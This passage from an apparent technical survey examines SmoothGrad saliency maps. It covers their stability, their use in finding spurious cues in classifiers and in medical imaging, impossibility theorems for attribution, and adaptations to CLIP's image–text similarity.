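Adding more noise can also make the map more stable but less detailed. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) studied this trade-off by changing the network instead of the image. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the networks' maps of the same test images. With 15% noise and 100 noisy copies, SmoothGrad raised the structural similarity (SSIM) of the two networks' maps from 0.163 to 0.227. The share of the top 500 pixels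 that the maps had in common rose from roughly 11% to 22%.

Smoothing doubled the overlap, but almost four fifths of the top pixels still differed between two networks with the same architecture and task. A SmoothGrad map therefore describes one trained network and is a poor basis for conclusions about what gazelles look like in general.

As σ increased, each smoothed map also moved further from its own plain gradient map. Ye and Farnia call this a loss of fidelity. Their measure is close to the explanation gap discussed earlier and has the same weakness. Moving away from the plain gradient is a loss only if the speckle matters for the question being asked. They recommend less smoothing for investigating a particular misclassification, and more for learning about the subject of the images, such as signs of disease in a scan.

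### Training the network to have stable maps

Changing how the network is trained is an alternative to averaging. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* suggested training networks to be less non-linear. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) later argued that networks that resist adversarial changes generally have clearer maps, however they became resistant.

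Clearer maps are not necessarily harder to attack. Levine and colleagues attacked the maps of two small MNIST networks and measured how many of the top quarter of pixels stayed in the top quarter. The overlap was 57.3% for a standard network and 58.5% for an adversarially trained one, while two unrelated maps would overlap by 25%. Adversarial training had taught the network to keep its label under attack, but these attacks change the map without changing the label. When Levine and colleagues instead penalised changes in the map during training, the overlap rose above 80% and accuracy fell only slightly.

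In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues tested smaller, random changes on the networks whose accuracy came up earlier: standard, adversarially trained, and adversarially trained with a blurring layer. When they added Gaussian noise to the images without changing the labels, the standard networks' maps changed most. Adversarial training made the maps more stable, and the blurring layer improved their stability further.

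They also measured sparsity and "relative output stability". The sparsity score is 0 if importance is spread evenly over all pixels and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of it. Relative output stability divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores, and takes the worst case among nearby images with the same label, so lower is better. These are the results for plain gradient maps, where Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing:

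| Measure and dataset | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Sparsity, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Sparsity, ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Output stability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Output stability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Output stability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

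Adversarial training made the maps sparser but worsened output stability. Bhusal and colleagues take this to mean that the maps can change while the predictions hardly do. The blurring layer reversed much of the decline in stability on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. The standard network still had the best output stability on all three datasets.

Part of this loss may come from the measure. If adversarial training cuts the change in a map from 0.4 to 0.3 and the change in the scores from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio rises from 2 to 3 even though the map has become more stable. The measure also divides each pixel's change by its original value, so a sparse map with many values near zero can get a poor score from tiny changes. The results with noisy images are easier to interpret.

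In their rating study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision scored maps for 20 images from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information was 2.08 for standard training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the blurring layer. The averages for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When asked which map was most comprehensible, 58% chose the one from the network with the blurring layer.

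The trust scores are a little worrying, because participants put more trust in the network with the blurring layer, which was about ten percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the standard one. Bhusal and colleagues tested plain gradients and Integrated Gradients but not SmoothGrad, so it is unclear how much the blurring layer would add to a map that averaging has already smoothed.

### A practical check

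Anyone with a SmoothGrad map can test its stability with a few more runs:

1. **Repeat the map with new noise.** Keep the image, class, σ and number of copies the same. Compare the two maps by rank correlation and by the overlap of their top 1,000 pixels. In a 224 × 224 map, two random rankings would share about 2% of these. Any difference here is sampling error, as in the comparison of two half-maps.
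2. **Alter the image slightly.** Raise or lower each pixel value at random by one or two brightness levels, or save the photograph again with mild compression. Check that the label stays the same and the class score barely moves. Make five or ten such versions.
3. **Map each version and compare it with the original map.** Use fresh noise each time, so that the results are comparable with those from the first step.
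4. **Compare the maps again at a coarser scale.** Average each map over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels before ranking. If the blocks agree but the pixels don't, the map can support a statement about the gazelle's head but not about a particular pixel.

Suppose the rank correlation is 0.90 between maps of the same image made with different noise, and 0.88 between maps of slightly different images. Then the map is about as stable as its sampling error allows. If the correlations are 0.90 and 0.40, the smoothed gradient itself changes between images that look the same. A larger σ may help, but the instability also comes from the network and belongs in the caption. If the first correlation is only 0.40, the map needs a larger number of noisy copies before the second correlation is informative.

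Testing with random alterations doesn't rule out a targeted attack, which can change a map far more than random noise of the same size. If someone had a reason to tamper with the photograph, passing this check is not enough to trust the map.

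## Using the maps to find faults in a classifier

People often make saliency maps to find out whether a classifier has learned something it shouldn't have. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner that took the X-ray. Such a cue is spurious, meaning that it goes along with the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. The network may therefore fail at a hospital with different scanners. A map can pass all the tests described so far and still not help a person notice a fault like this.

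### Confirming a suspected cue

Researchers can add a cue to the training images so that they know what the classifier relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. When shown pictures of sky or bamboo without animals, the network still answered "bird" for sky and "dog" for bamboo 97% of the time.

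One experiment compared a faulty classifier's saliency maps with a mask that marks the whole background and leaves the animal dark. SmoothGrad, with 50 noisy copies and 15% noise, had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.63 with this mask, and the plain gradient had 0.62, so smoothing made almost no difference. Either map would show the fault to someone who already suspected the background. Smoothing may help other methods more. In another experiment with a planted cue, *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) found that a smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients did better than the ordinary version.

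The maps were less useful for finding other faults. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps of the same training image from two networks, one that had learned it with the right label and one with the wrong label. The maps looked much the same, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods. They also compared SmoothGrad maps of clothing pictures from a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits. The SSIM was 0.54 although the correlation between the two pixel rankings was almost zero, so someone judging by eye could easily miss the difference.

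In a study with 54 people, participants played quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and one kind of map, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. These are the median ratings:

| Classifier | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
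| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the classifier with wrong training labels mostly because of its predictions, and paid little attention to the maps. For the classifier trained on planted backgrounds, most of them said the map did not highlight what they expected, so the maps probably influenced their ratings. But the ratings varied widely, and some participants still recommended the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people may depend less on the predictions in tasks where they can't judge the labels themselves.

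### Searching for an unknown cue

In practice, the person inspecting a classifier often has no particular cue in mind. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with three cues: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds, and the cue appeared only in training images of one class.

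To check that a classifier relied on the cue, they added it to images that the classifier had put in other classes and measured how many switched to the cue's class. They counted a classifier as faulty if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

If the image being explained doesn't contain the tag, no map of that image can highlight it, however many noisy copies the user averages. To find the fault, the user would have to notice something odd about the map of an ordinary hand. SmoothGrad maps of such images from faulty and normal classifiers had similarities of only 0.33 to 0.41. But Ye and Farnia found an even lower similarity, 0.227, between the SmoothGrad maps of two ordinary ImageNet networks, which suggests that maps can differ this much without any fault. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ.

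Images that do contain the tag bring the opposite problem. The table gives the similarity between the SmoothGrad map of a tagged image and a mask that marks only the tag:

| Task | Classifier that relies on the tag | Classifier that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dog breeds | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Only the bone-age figures differ by clearly more than their margins of error, so a bright tag in the map is weak evidence that the classifier uses the tag. This result may be partly due to the measure, because the SSIM score also rises when two pictures are dark in the same places, and the mask is dark almost everywhere. However, even an untrained convolutional network can bring out edges, and a printed tag has very sharp ones. For the blurred background, none of the maps reliably showed the fault, even to someone who knew about the blur.

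Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. They saw only the predictions, or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user has defined. The median ratings of the faulty classifier, on the same scale from 1 to 5, were:

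| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The paper concludes that no method worked without a warning, and that only TCAV led participants to reject the classifier when they had been warned. This slightly understates SmoothGrad's effect. Its maps lowered the median rating for the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, while the median for the normal classifier stayed at 4, so they made participants more doubtful about the faulty one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company would probably not withdraw a product because its testers were undecided.

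*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favorable conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cautions that the results of current evaluations of this kind might not hold in real use. Real cues could well be harder to spot than a hospital tag.

### Tracing an error back to the training images

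A cue that is missing from the test image may still be visible in the training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses this to find a planted cue, a red square added to the bottom right corner of training images of sheep. A ResNet-18 trained with these images to tell sheep from cows often mistook sheep without the square for cows. The Grad-CAM map of one misclassified sheep mainly highlights the animal, so it looks reasonable and doesn't reveal the problem.

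The method looks for the cause in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss (the error that training minimises) with respect to the network's weights, for the test image and for every training image.
2. Rank the training images by the cosine similarity between their gradient and the test image's gradient. If the cosine is positive, a small training step on that image would also reduce the loss on the test image. If it is negative, the step would increase it.
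3. For the training images at either end of the ranking, compute the derivative of the cosine with respect to each pixel, and average it over noisy copies of the training image.

For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square. The user doesn't need to suspect the square beforehand, because the ranking puts images that contain it at the top.

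A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the maps. The network trained for one step on a training image in which all but the top 20% of pixels were replaced with the dataset's average. The loss on the matching test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% of the pixels raised it by 0.083.

The sheep example is only a demonstration. The researchers already knew about the square, which is easy to see, and applied Grad-CAM only to a test image that didn't contain it. They also didn't test whether other people could find the square this way. In the 200-person study, showing participants influential training images without maps did not lead them to reject the faulty classifier. Highlighting the relevant pixels in those images might help, and seems a more promising use of smoothing than making another map of the test image.

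### Locating disease in medical images

Studies of medical images often compare a map with an outline drawn by a doctor. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the outlined region and the highlighted region each cover 100 pixels and share 40, the score is 40/160, or 0.25.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods this way on ten conditions. The methods included Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, but not SmoothGrad. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set to show how well radiologists agree.

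Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. On average, its overlap with the reference was 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often. The gap was largest for small or complicated shapes and for conditions that appeared in several places. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76.2% lower, but for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, it was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'.

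Arun and colleagues included SmoothGrad among the eight saliency methods they tested on X-rays for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pneumonia. According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, they concluded that saliency maps need extra scrutiny in a field as risky as medical imaging.

In many medical papers that use SmoothGrad, the only test of a map is whether it makes sense to a specialist. *Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection* averages 50 gradients for a picture of a melanoma and reports that the brightest areas are near the centre of the lesion. For *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, two pathologists reviewed maps that were each made from eight noisy copies of an image. *Transfer learning with class activation maps in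 compositions driving plaque classification* assesses SmoothGrad maps of ultrasound images by eye.

Overlap and visual review both measure how well a map agrees with people. Suppose a classifier recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the drain and could have no overlap with the radiologist's outline. A program that highlighted the upper chest in every X-ray, without using the classifier, would score better. Sarpong and Commey also note that a map can match an annotation perfectly while the model relies on something outside the annotated area.

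Poor overlap is just as ambiguous. In the chest X-ray study, the classifier was very good at detecting support devices such as tubes, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's overlap for them was only 0.163. The map may have been wrong, or the classifier may have needed only the tip of a tube or a different part of the image. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the classifier or the map is responsible for poor results.

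*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* measures, without using outlines, how the prediction recovers as a program restores the highlighted parts of a chest X-ray. On this measure, where higher is better, Integrated Gradients scored 0.711, a random mask 0.683, and Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad 0.639. The paper recommends caution with the measure because it disagreed with how focused the maps looked. That disagreement is weak evidence against the measure, since a focused map can be wrong. The problems with removal tests described earlier are a better reason for caution.

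### Predicting what a change would do

A user may also want to know whether the score would rise or fall if a particular feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large group of methods can't answer this reliably. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** As explained earlier, the values add up to the image's score minus the baseline score, or minus the average score if there are several baselines.
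- **Linearity.** If the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's value depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

One pixel is enough to show the problem. Let its value be 0.5 and the baseline 0, and consider two possible scores:

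- A(t) = 2t
- B(t) = 6t up to t = 0.25, and 2 − 2t after that

Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at t = 0.5. A complete method therefore has to give the pixel a value of 1 in both cases. But if the pixel rises to 0.6, A rises to 1.2 and B falls to 0.8.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any two ways the score might behave near the current value. Suppose a user tries to decide between the two behaviours from the feature's value alone. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising one behaviour, and specificity the chance of recognising the other, each for the least favourable network. Then

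specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gives 50% for both, and no rule based on a complete and linear method can raise one without lowering the other. The theorem requires that at least part of the baseline lie outside the range of changes in question, and that the family of networks be flexible enough to include functions like B. ReLU networks easily meet the second condition.

A guarantee about the worst-case network could be too pessimistic for ordinary ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered the simple scores axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a Gaussian distribution. For a range of baselines, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

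The theorem does not cover SmoothGrad, which does not satisfy completeness. For score B with σ = 0.1, the averaged slope at 0.5 is about −1.95, so SmoothGrad correctly predicts that the score will fall. With σ = 0.5, enough noisy copies land on the steep part below 0.25 to make the average +0.47, which has the wrong sign. The noise level has to suit the size of the change the user is asking about.

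Applying SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients doesn't avoid the problem, because the averaged value still depends on the score at the baseline. That score can take any value without affecting the scores near the image.

The experiments are less encouraging for SmoothGrad than the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the maps could be used to predict the direction of the effect and to identify the features with large effects. On tabular data, plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better than guessing. On the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, every method did about as well as guessing.

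The noise had a reported variance of 0.1, which means σ = 0.32 for pixel values between 0 and 1. This is well above the usual 10% to 20% of the pixel range and may have hurt SmoothGrad, but plain gradients did no better. A single pixel has very little effect on most predictions, so the maps might be better at predicting what happens when a whole region changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: change the feature and run the network again. Suppose that the output never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the feature, and that the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ. Then n random trials will find it with probability at least

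1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials are enough for a 92% chance. Ten pixels that can all change independently require about 20,000 trials. A user who suspects a watermark can avoid most of these trials by erasing the whole watermark at once.

### The case for using the maps anyway

Direct tests are better than a map for answering a specific question, but the user first needs to know what to change. SmoothGrad gives every pixel a value using about 50 forward and backward passes. With signed averaging, that value is exactly the slope of the smoothed score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the plain gradient can perfectly distinguish features that matter from those that don't. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* recommends SmoothGrad as a complement to Grad-CAM because it makes the maps more stable.

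If a map highlights the hospital tag, the user can test whether the classifier relies on it by erasing the tag from 100 images, pasting it into 100 images that the classifier puts in other classes, and counting how many predictions change. For the knee X-rays, the SmoothGrad maps matched the tag almost equally well for the faulty classifier (0.49) and the normal one (0.48), but pasting in the tag changed more than 85% of the faulty classifier's predictions and less than 10% of the normal one's.

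*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) argues that relying on LIME, SmoothGrad or SHAP may be worse than having no explanation, because people tend to trust an algorithm more when it comes with an explanation, even a wrong one. The paper has no new experiments, and the 200-person study is evidence against this for SmoothGrad, whose maps made people more doubtful of a faulty classifier. But the worry is reasonable, because participants in the 65-person study put more trust in less accurate networks with clearer maps.

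The risk is greatest when a map looks fine, as Grad-CAM's map of the misclassified sheep did. Such a map can't rule out that the classifier relies on a cue that is missing from the image, or on one, like blur, that has no clear shape. Comparing the classifier's accuracy across hospitals, scanners or backgrounds can reveal such faults without any map.

### What to report with a map

Sarpong and Commey's checklist asks for the model, the score and the features being explained, the details of the method, and the evidence that the map is sound. It applies to many methods, so some items need adapting. SmoothGrad on plain gradients has no baseline, for instance, but its noise level and averaging rule are essential. Here is an example for a knee X-ray, with invented results:

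| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier and score | ResNet-50, class score for "arthritis", same class for all noisy copies |
| Noise level | σ = 15% of the range of input values |
| Sample count | 50 copies, random seed 1, correlation of 0.85 between the two half-maps |
| Averaging rule | Mean of the signed gradients |
| Display | Absolute values, capped at the 99th percentile, no multiplication by the image |
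| Randomisation test | Signed rank correlation of 0.04 after scrambling all the weights |
| Removal test | Deletion score of 0.31, compared with 0.44 for a random order |
| Stability | Rank correlation of 0.80 after changing pixels by one brightness level |
| Known weaknesses | Saturated regions may look dark |
| Direct test | Erasing the hospital tag changed 3 of 100 predictions |

The name "SmoothGrad Squared" can mislead because it refers to two different averaging rules. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues square the averaged gradient, whereas Hooker and colleagues square each gradient before averaging.

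It also helps to report whether the user suspected the tag before making the map, and how many images and noise levels they tried. A tag highlighted in the first map of a randomly chosen X-ray is a better reason to investigate than one first highlighted in the fortieth map.

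## Applying smoothed gradients to image–text matching models

An ImageNet classifier has scores for 1,000 classes and nothing else, so it can't produce a map for "a dog playing with a frisbee". CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, can score any image against any caption. Its image encoder turns the image into a vector u, a list of several hundred numbers, and its text encoder turns the caption into a vector t of the same length. The match score is their cosine similarity:

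S = (u·t)/(‖u‖·‖t‖)

S runs from −1 to 1. OpenAI trained both encoders on images and captions from the web, raising the similarity of true pairs and lowering that of mismatched ones. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each class and picks the caption with the highest similarity to the image.

SmoothGrad uses the image–text similarity in place of the class score, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. The caption is the same for every noisy copy of the image, so the text encoder runs only once. The resulting map shows which pixels raise the match with the caption.

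A negative value in such a map can be misread as evidence against the caption. Suppose the image vector is (3, 4), with the first number for "dog" and the second for "frisbee", and the caption "dog" has the vector (1, 0). The similarity is 0.6, and its gradient with respect to the image vector is (0.128, −0.096). Increasing the "frisbee" number lowers the similarity because it turns the image vector away from the caption vector, not because frisbees are evidence against dogs. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) derive a similar correction term for features inside CLIP.

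### Adding noise to the caption

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to a caption, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. But the text encoder first replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with an embedding, a vector learned in training, and noise can be added to this vector. *GrAInS* (2025) defines SmoothGrad this way for models that generate text, although it found Integrated Gradients more reliable. Each token's gradient is a vector, so it must be reduced to one number, such as its length, to make a map of the words.

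Image and text need separate noise levels, because the usual 10% to 20% applies only to photographs. After CLIP's preprocessing, 15% noise on the pixels means a σ of about 0.6. If the values in a word's embedding are typically around 0.02, the same σ would add noise 30 times their size. A sensible start is to set the text noise as a fraction of the embeddings' standard deviation and check that the image–text similarity doesn't drop sharply.

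A saliency map of the image doesn't need noise in the caption. The image and caption are encoded separately, so if their noise is independent, the average similarity is the dot product of the average image vector and the average caption vector, with every vector scaled to length 1 before averaging. Adding noise to the caption therefore only replaces its vector with an average of nearby ones, and doesn't smooth out the rapid changes in similarity caused by small changes to the pixels.

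### Patches and competing captions

Many versions of CLIP use a vision transformer as the image encoder. The ViT-B/16 version cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It adds a class token to collect information about the whole image. In each layer, a step called self-attention gives every token a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Of these tokens, CLIP uses only the class token from the last layer to compute the similarity between image and text (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Grad-ECLIP*).

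The gradient reaches the pixels through the same set of linear filters in every patch, which can leave a visible grid in the map. Averaging the map over each patch removes the grid but leaves only 14 × 14 values. SmoothGrad may also have little speckle to remove, since it lowered the graininess measure by less than 1% for the ImageNet transformer in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. Smoothing probably matters more for CLIP versions that use a ResNet with ReLUs.

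The similarity with one caption doesn't depend on any other caption, but CLIP's choice between captions does. To get probabilities, the released models multiply the similarities by 100 and apply a softmax. If "a gazelle" has a similarity of 0.28 and "an impala" 0.25, the probabilities are 95% and 5%. The gradient of the gazelle probability is then

4.5 × (gradient for "gazelle" − gradient for "impala")

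This map omits anything that raises both similarities equally. If the other caption is "a car", with a similarity of 0.15, the factor drops from 4.5 to about 0.0002 and the map almost vanishes. According to *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), some papers apply Grad-CAM to the similarity itself and others to a softmax over captions. A softmax map is hard to interpret without the list of captions.

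### Which word goes with which region

A gradient map can show that a region matters to the match, but not which word it matches. Let a₁ and a₂ be features of two image regions, b₁ and b₂ features of two words, and the score

s = a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The score a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ pairs the first image region with the first word and the second region with the second word. If all four values are 1, the score is 2 and each of the four derivatives is 1. The crossed score a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ has the same value and derivatives, so the separate image and text maps are identical even though the pairing is reversed. SmoothGrad can't help, because the averaged derivatives are still 1 for both scores.

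The mixed second derivative does distinguish them. Differentiating with respect to a₁ and then b₁ gives 1 for the first score and 0 for the crossed one. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, build a method for CLIP on this idea. They choose a black image r_a and a caption of padding tokens r_b as references, and start from

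f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

where f is the similarity. This expression removes whatever the image or the caption contributes alone, and it equals a double integral of the mixed second derivative. Because the encoders are separate, the double integral splits into one integral for each. The contribution of image feature i paired with text feature j is

A_ij = (a − r_a)_i · [Σ_k Jᵃ_ki·Jᵇ_kj] · (b − r_b)_j

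Jᵃ contains the derivatives of each number k in the image vector with respect to each image feature, averaged along a straight line from the reference to the input, as in Integrated Gradients. Jᵇ contains the corresponding averaged derivatives for the caption. If both references are zero, the first score above gives A₁₁ = A₂₂ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, while the crossed score gives A₁₂ = A₂₁ = 1.

The pair values add up to the expression above, apart from numerical error. They add up to the similarity only if the other three terms are close to zero, which a user can check by computing them. Computing attributions all the way back to the pixels takes a lot of computing power, so Moeller and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer of each encoder and use 50 steps along the line. At that layer, each patch's token already contains information from other patches, so a highlighted patch is only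 loosely tied to the pixels at that position.

The experiments use photographs with boxes around the objects. For a word in the caption, the top-ranked patch fell inside the right object's box 79.0% of the time on the COCO dataset with OpenAI's model, compared with 54.6% for a second-order version of Grad-CAM. Removing patches in order of importance gave an area under the similarity curve of 16.3, compared with 20.5 for a random order (lower is better). The four competing methods scored between 20.3 and 24.0, at best barely better than random.

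In photographs with two different objects, a word's attribution to its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and its attribution to the other object was negative in 65.6%. A mismatch between a word and an object therefore often lowers CLIP's score for the caption. A first-order map hides this because it adds up the effects of all the words. About half of the clear failures came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where the same objects usually appear together.

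A second-order version of SmoothGrad would average each encoder's derivatives over noise, with a separate σ for image and text, and multiply the two averages as in the formula for A. The result is the mixed second derivative of the smoothed similarity. It would show which parts of the image and text are paired, but like any derivative, it would measure sensitivity rather than contribution.

With the caption held fixed, Integrated Gradients gives a valid map of the image for models like CLIP, but the map doesn't show which parts of the caption match which parts of the image. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) overstates this limit when it says that Integrated Gradients is not applicable to such models. It instead applies the method of Moeller and colleagues to predict where people look.

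FIxLIP, from *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025), also finds pairs, but without gradients. It hides many random sets of patches and words, records the image–text similarity each time, and fits a model with one term for each patch or word and one for each pair. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) extends FIxLIP to a medical version of CLIP.

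### The maps people make for CLIP

Most published saliency maps for CLIP use gradients with respect to the transformer's internal values instead of the pixels. Grad-CAM treats the patch tokens as feature maps and weights them by the gradient of the image–text similarity. The last layer's patch tokens don't affect the similarity, so their gradient is zero and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier layer.

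Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine gradients with attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights. The method multiplies each weight by the gradient of the score with respect to it, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. For example, if the class token gives a patch a weight of 0.6 in one head, with gradient 2, and 0.8 in another, with gradient −1, the products are 1.2 and −0.8 and the average after clipping is 0.6. These averages form a matrix Ā for each layer. Starting with R as the identity matrix, the method updates

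R ← R + Ā·R

at every layer, which tracks information that passes from one patch to another before it reaches the class token. The class token's row of R becomes the map.

*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) drops the multiplication by the attention weights and uses the gradient alone. At each layer, it averages the tokens, compares the average with the caption, and takes the gradient of that score with respect to the layer's attention weights. It then sets negative values to zero and averages over heads, tokens and layers. A patch that gets little attention can therefore still rank high if more attention to it would raise the score. Sensitivity differs from contribution here in the same way as it does for pixels.

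Grad-ECLIP uses the last attention layer. The importance of patch i is

Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ·Σ_c w_c·v_ic)

where v_ic is channel c of the information that the patch offers to the class token, and w_c is the gradient of the similarity with respect to that channel of the layer's output. The factor λᵢ measures how well the patch fits what the class token is looking for. Zhao and colleagues rescale this fit to run from 0 to 1, because CLIP's own softmax concentrates nearly all the weight on a few patches. They also run the layer with one attention head instead of its usual twelve, which gives cleaner maps, but of a slightly altered model.

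Zhao and colleagues compared these methods, except LeGrad, on ImageNet photographs with the correct class name as the caption. Here the deletion and insertion scores are averages of accuracy, not of the class probability:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Brightest point on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention weights | 0.383 | 0.249 | 12% |
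| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 18% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.336 | 0.361 | 47% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 89% |

Grad-ECLIP has the best figures in every column, and *PhaseWin* (2026) still uses it as the CLIP-specific baseline. The evidence that it helps people is weaker. In a study with 34 participants, the share who could tell which of two captions CLIP would score higher rose from 67.6% to 80.0% with the maps. The reported p-value of 0.032 fits a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.07. Participants always answered the questions with maps second, so practice may explain part of the gain.

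Bousselham and colleagues tested LeGrad on OpenCLIP, a family of open reproductions of CLIP. On OpenImagesV7, which covers 5,827 kinds of object, LeGrad scored 48.4 for localisation, compared with 9.4 for TextSpan, a method without gradients, and 8.7 for Grad-CAM. But when they erased the top-ranked regions of ImageNet photographs, LeGrad and TextSpan scored almost the same, 15.06 and 15.10. The localisation test counts a pixel as highlighted only if its value exceeds half the scale, so when a map has a few extreme values, almost none of its other pixels count. Part of LeGrad's lead on that test may therefore come from how evenly its values are spread.

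None of these result tables include SmoothGrad, and neither do those of Moeller and colleagues. Bousselham and colleagues cite it but do not compare against it. The case for using SmoothGrad on CLIP therefore rests on results from ordinary classifiers, and its small effect on transformers suggests that any benefit would be modest.

A user could also average the maps from one of the CLIP methods over noisy copies of the image. Clipping negative values should then come after averaging, so that opposite signs can cancel as they do in ordinary SmoothGrad.

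*SurgXBench* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses these maps as evidence about CLIP and models trained on surgical videos. In one example, a surgical model correctly matched a frame with "The grasper is in the image", with a higher score than CLIP, but its map mostly missed the grasper. The paper measures what share of the highlighted area lies on the predicted instrument, and what share lies on any instrument. The second share is useful for wrong predictions, because it can separate a model that used the instrument but misnamed it from one that used something else. As with chest X-rays, though, poor overlap may come from a flaw in the map rather than the model.

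### Captions that name absent objects

For a photograph of a dog and the caption "cat", the map often highlights the dog. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) trace this to the caption vectors. They compared the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes in pairs and found an average cosine similarity of 0.59 and a minimum of 0.10, so CLIP's vectors for any two names were at least slightly similar.

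Suppose the vector for "dog" is (1, 0) and the vector for "cat" is (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the similarity is linear in the caption vector, so

map for "cat" = 0.6 × map for "dog" + 0.8 × map for the direction (0, 1)

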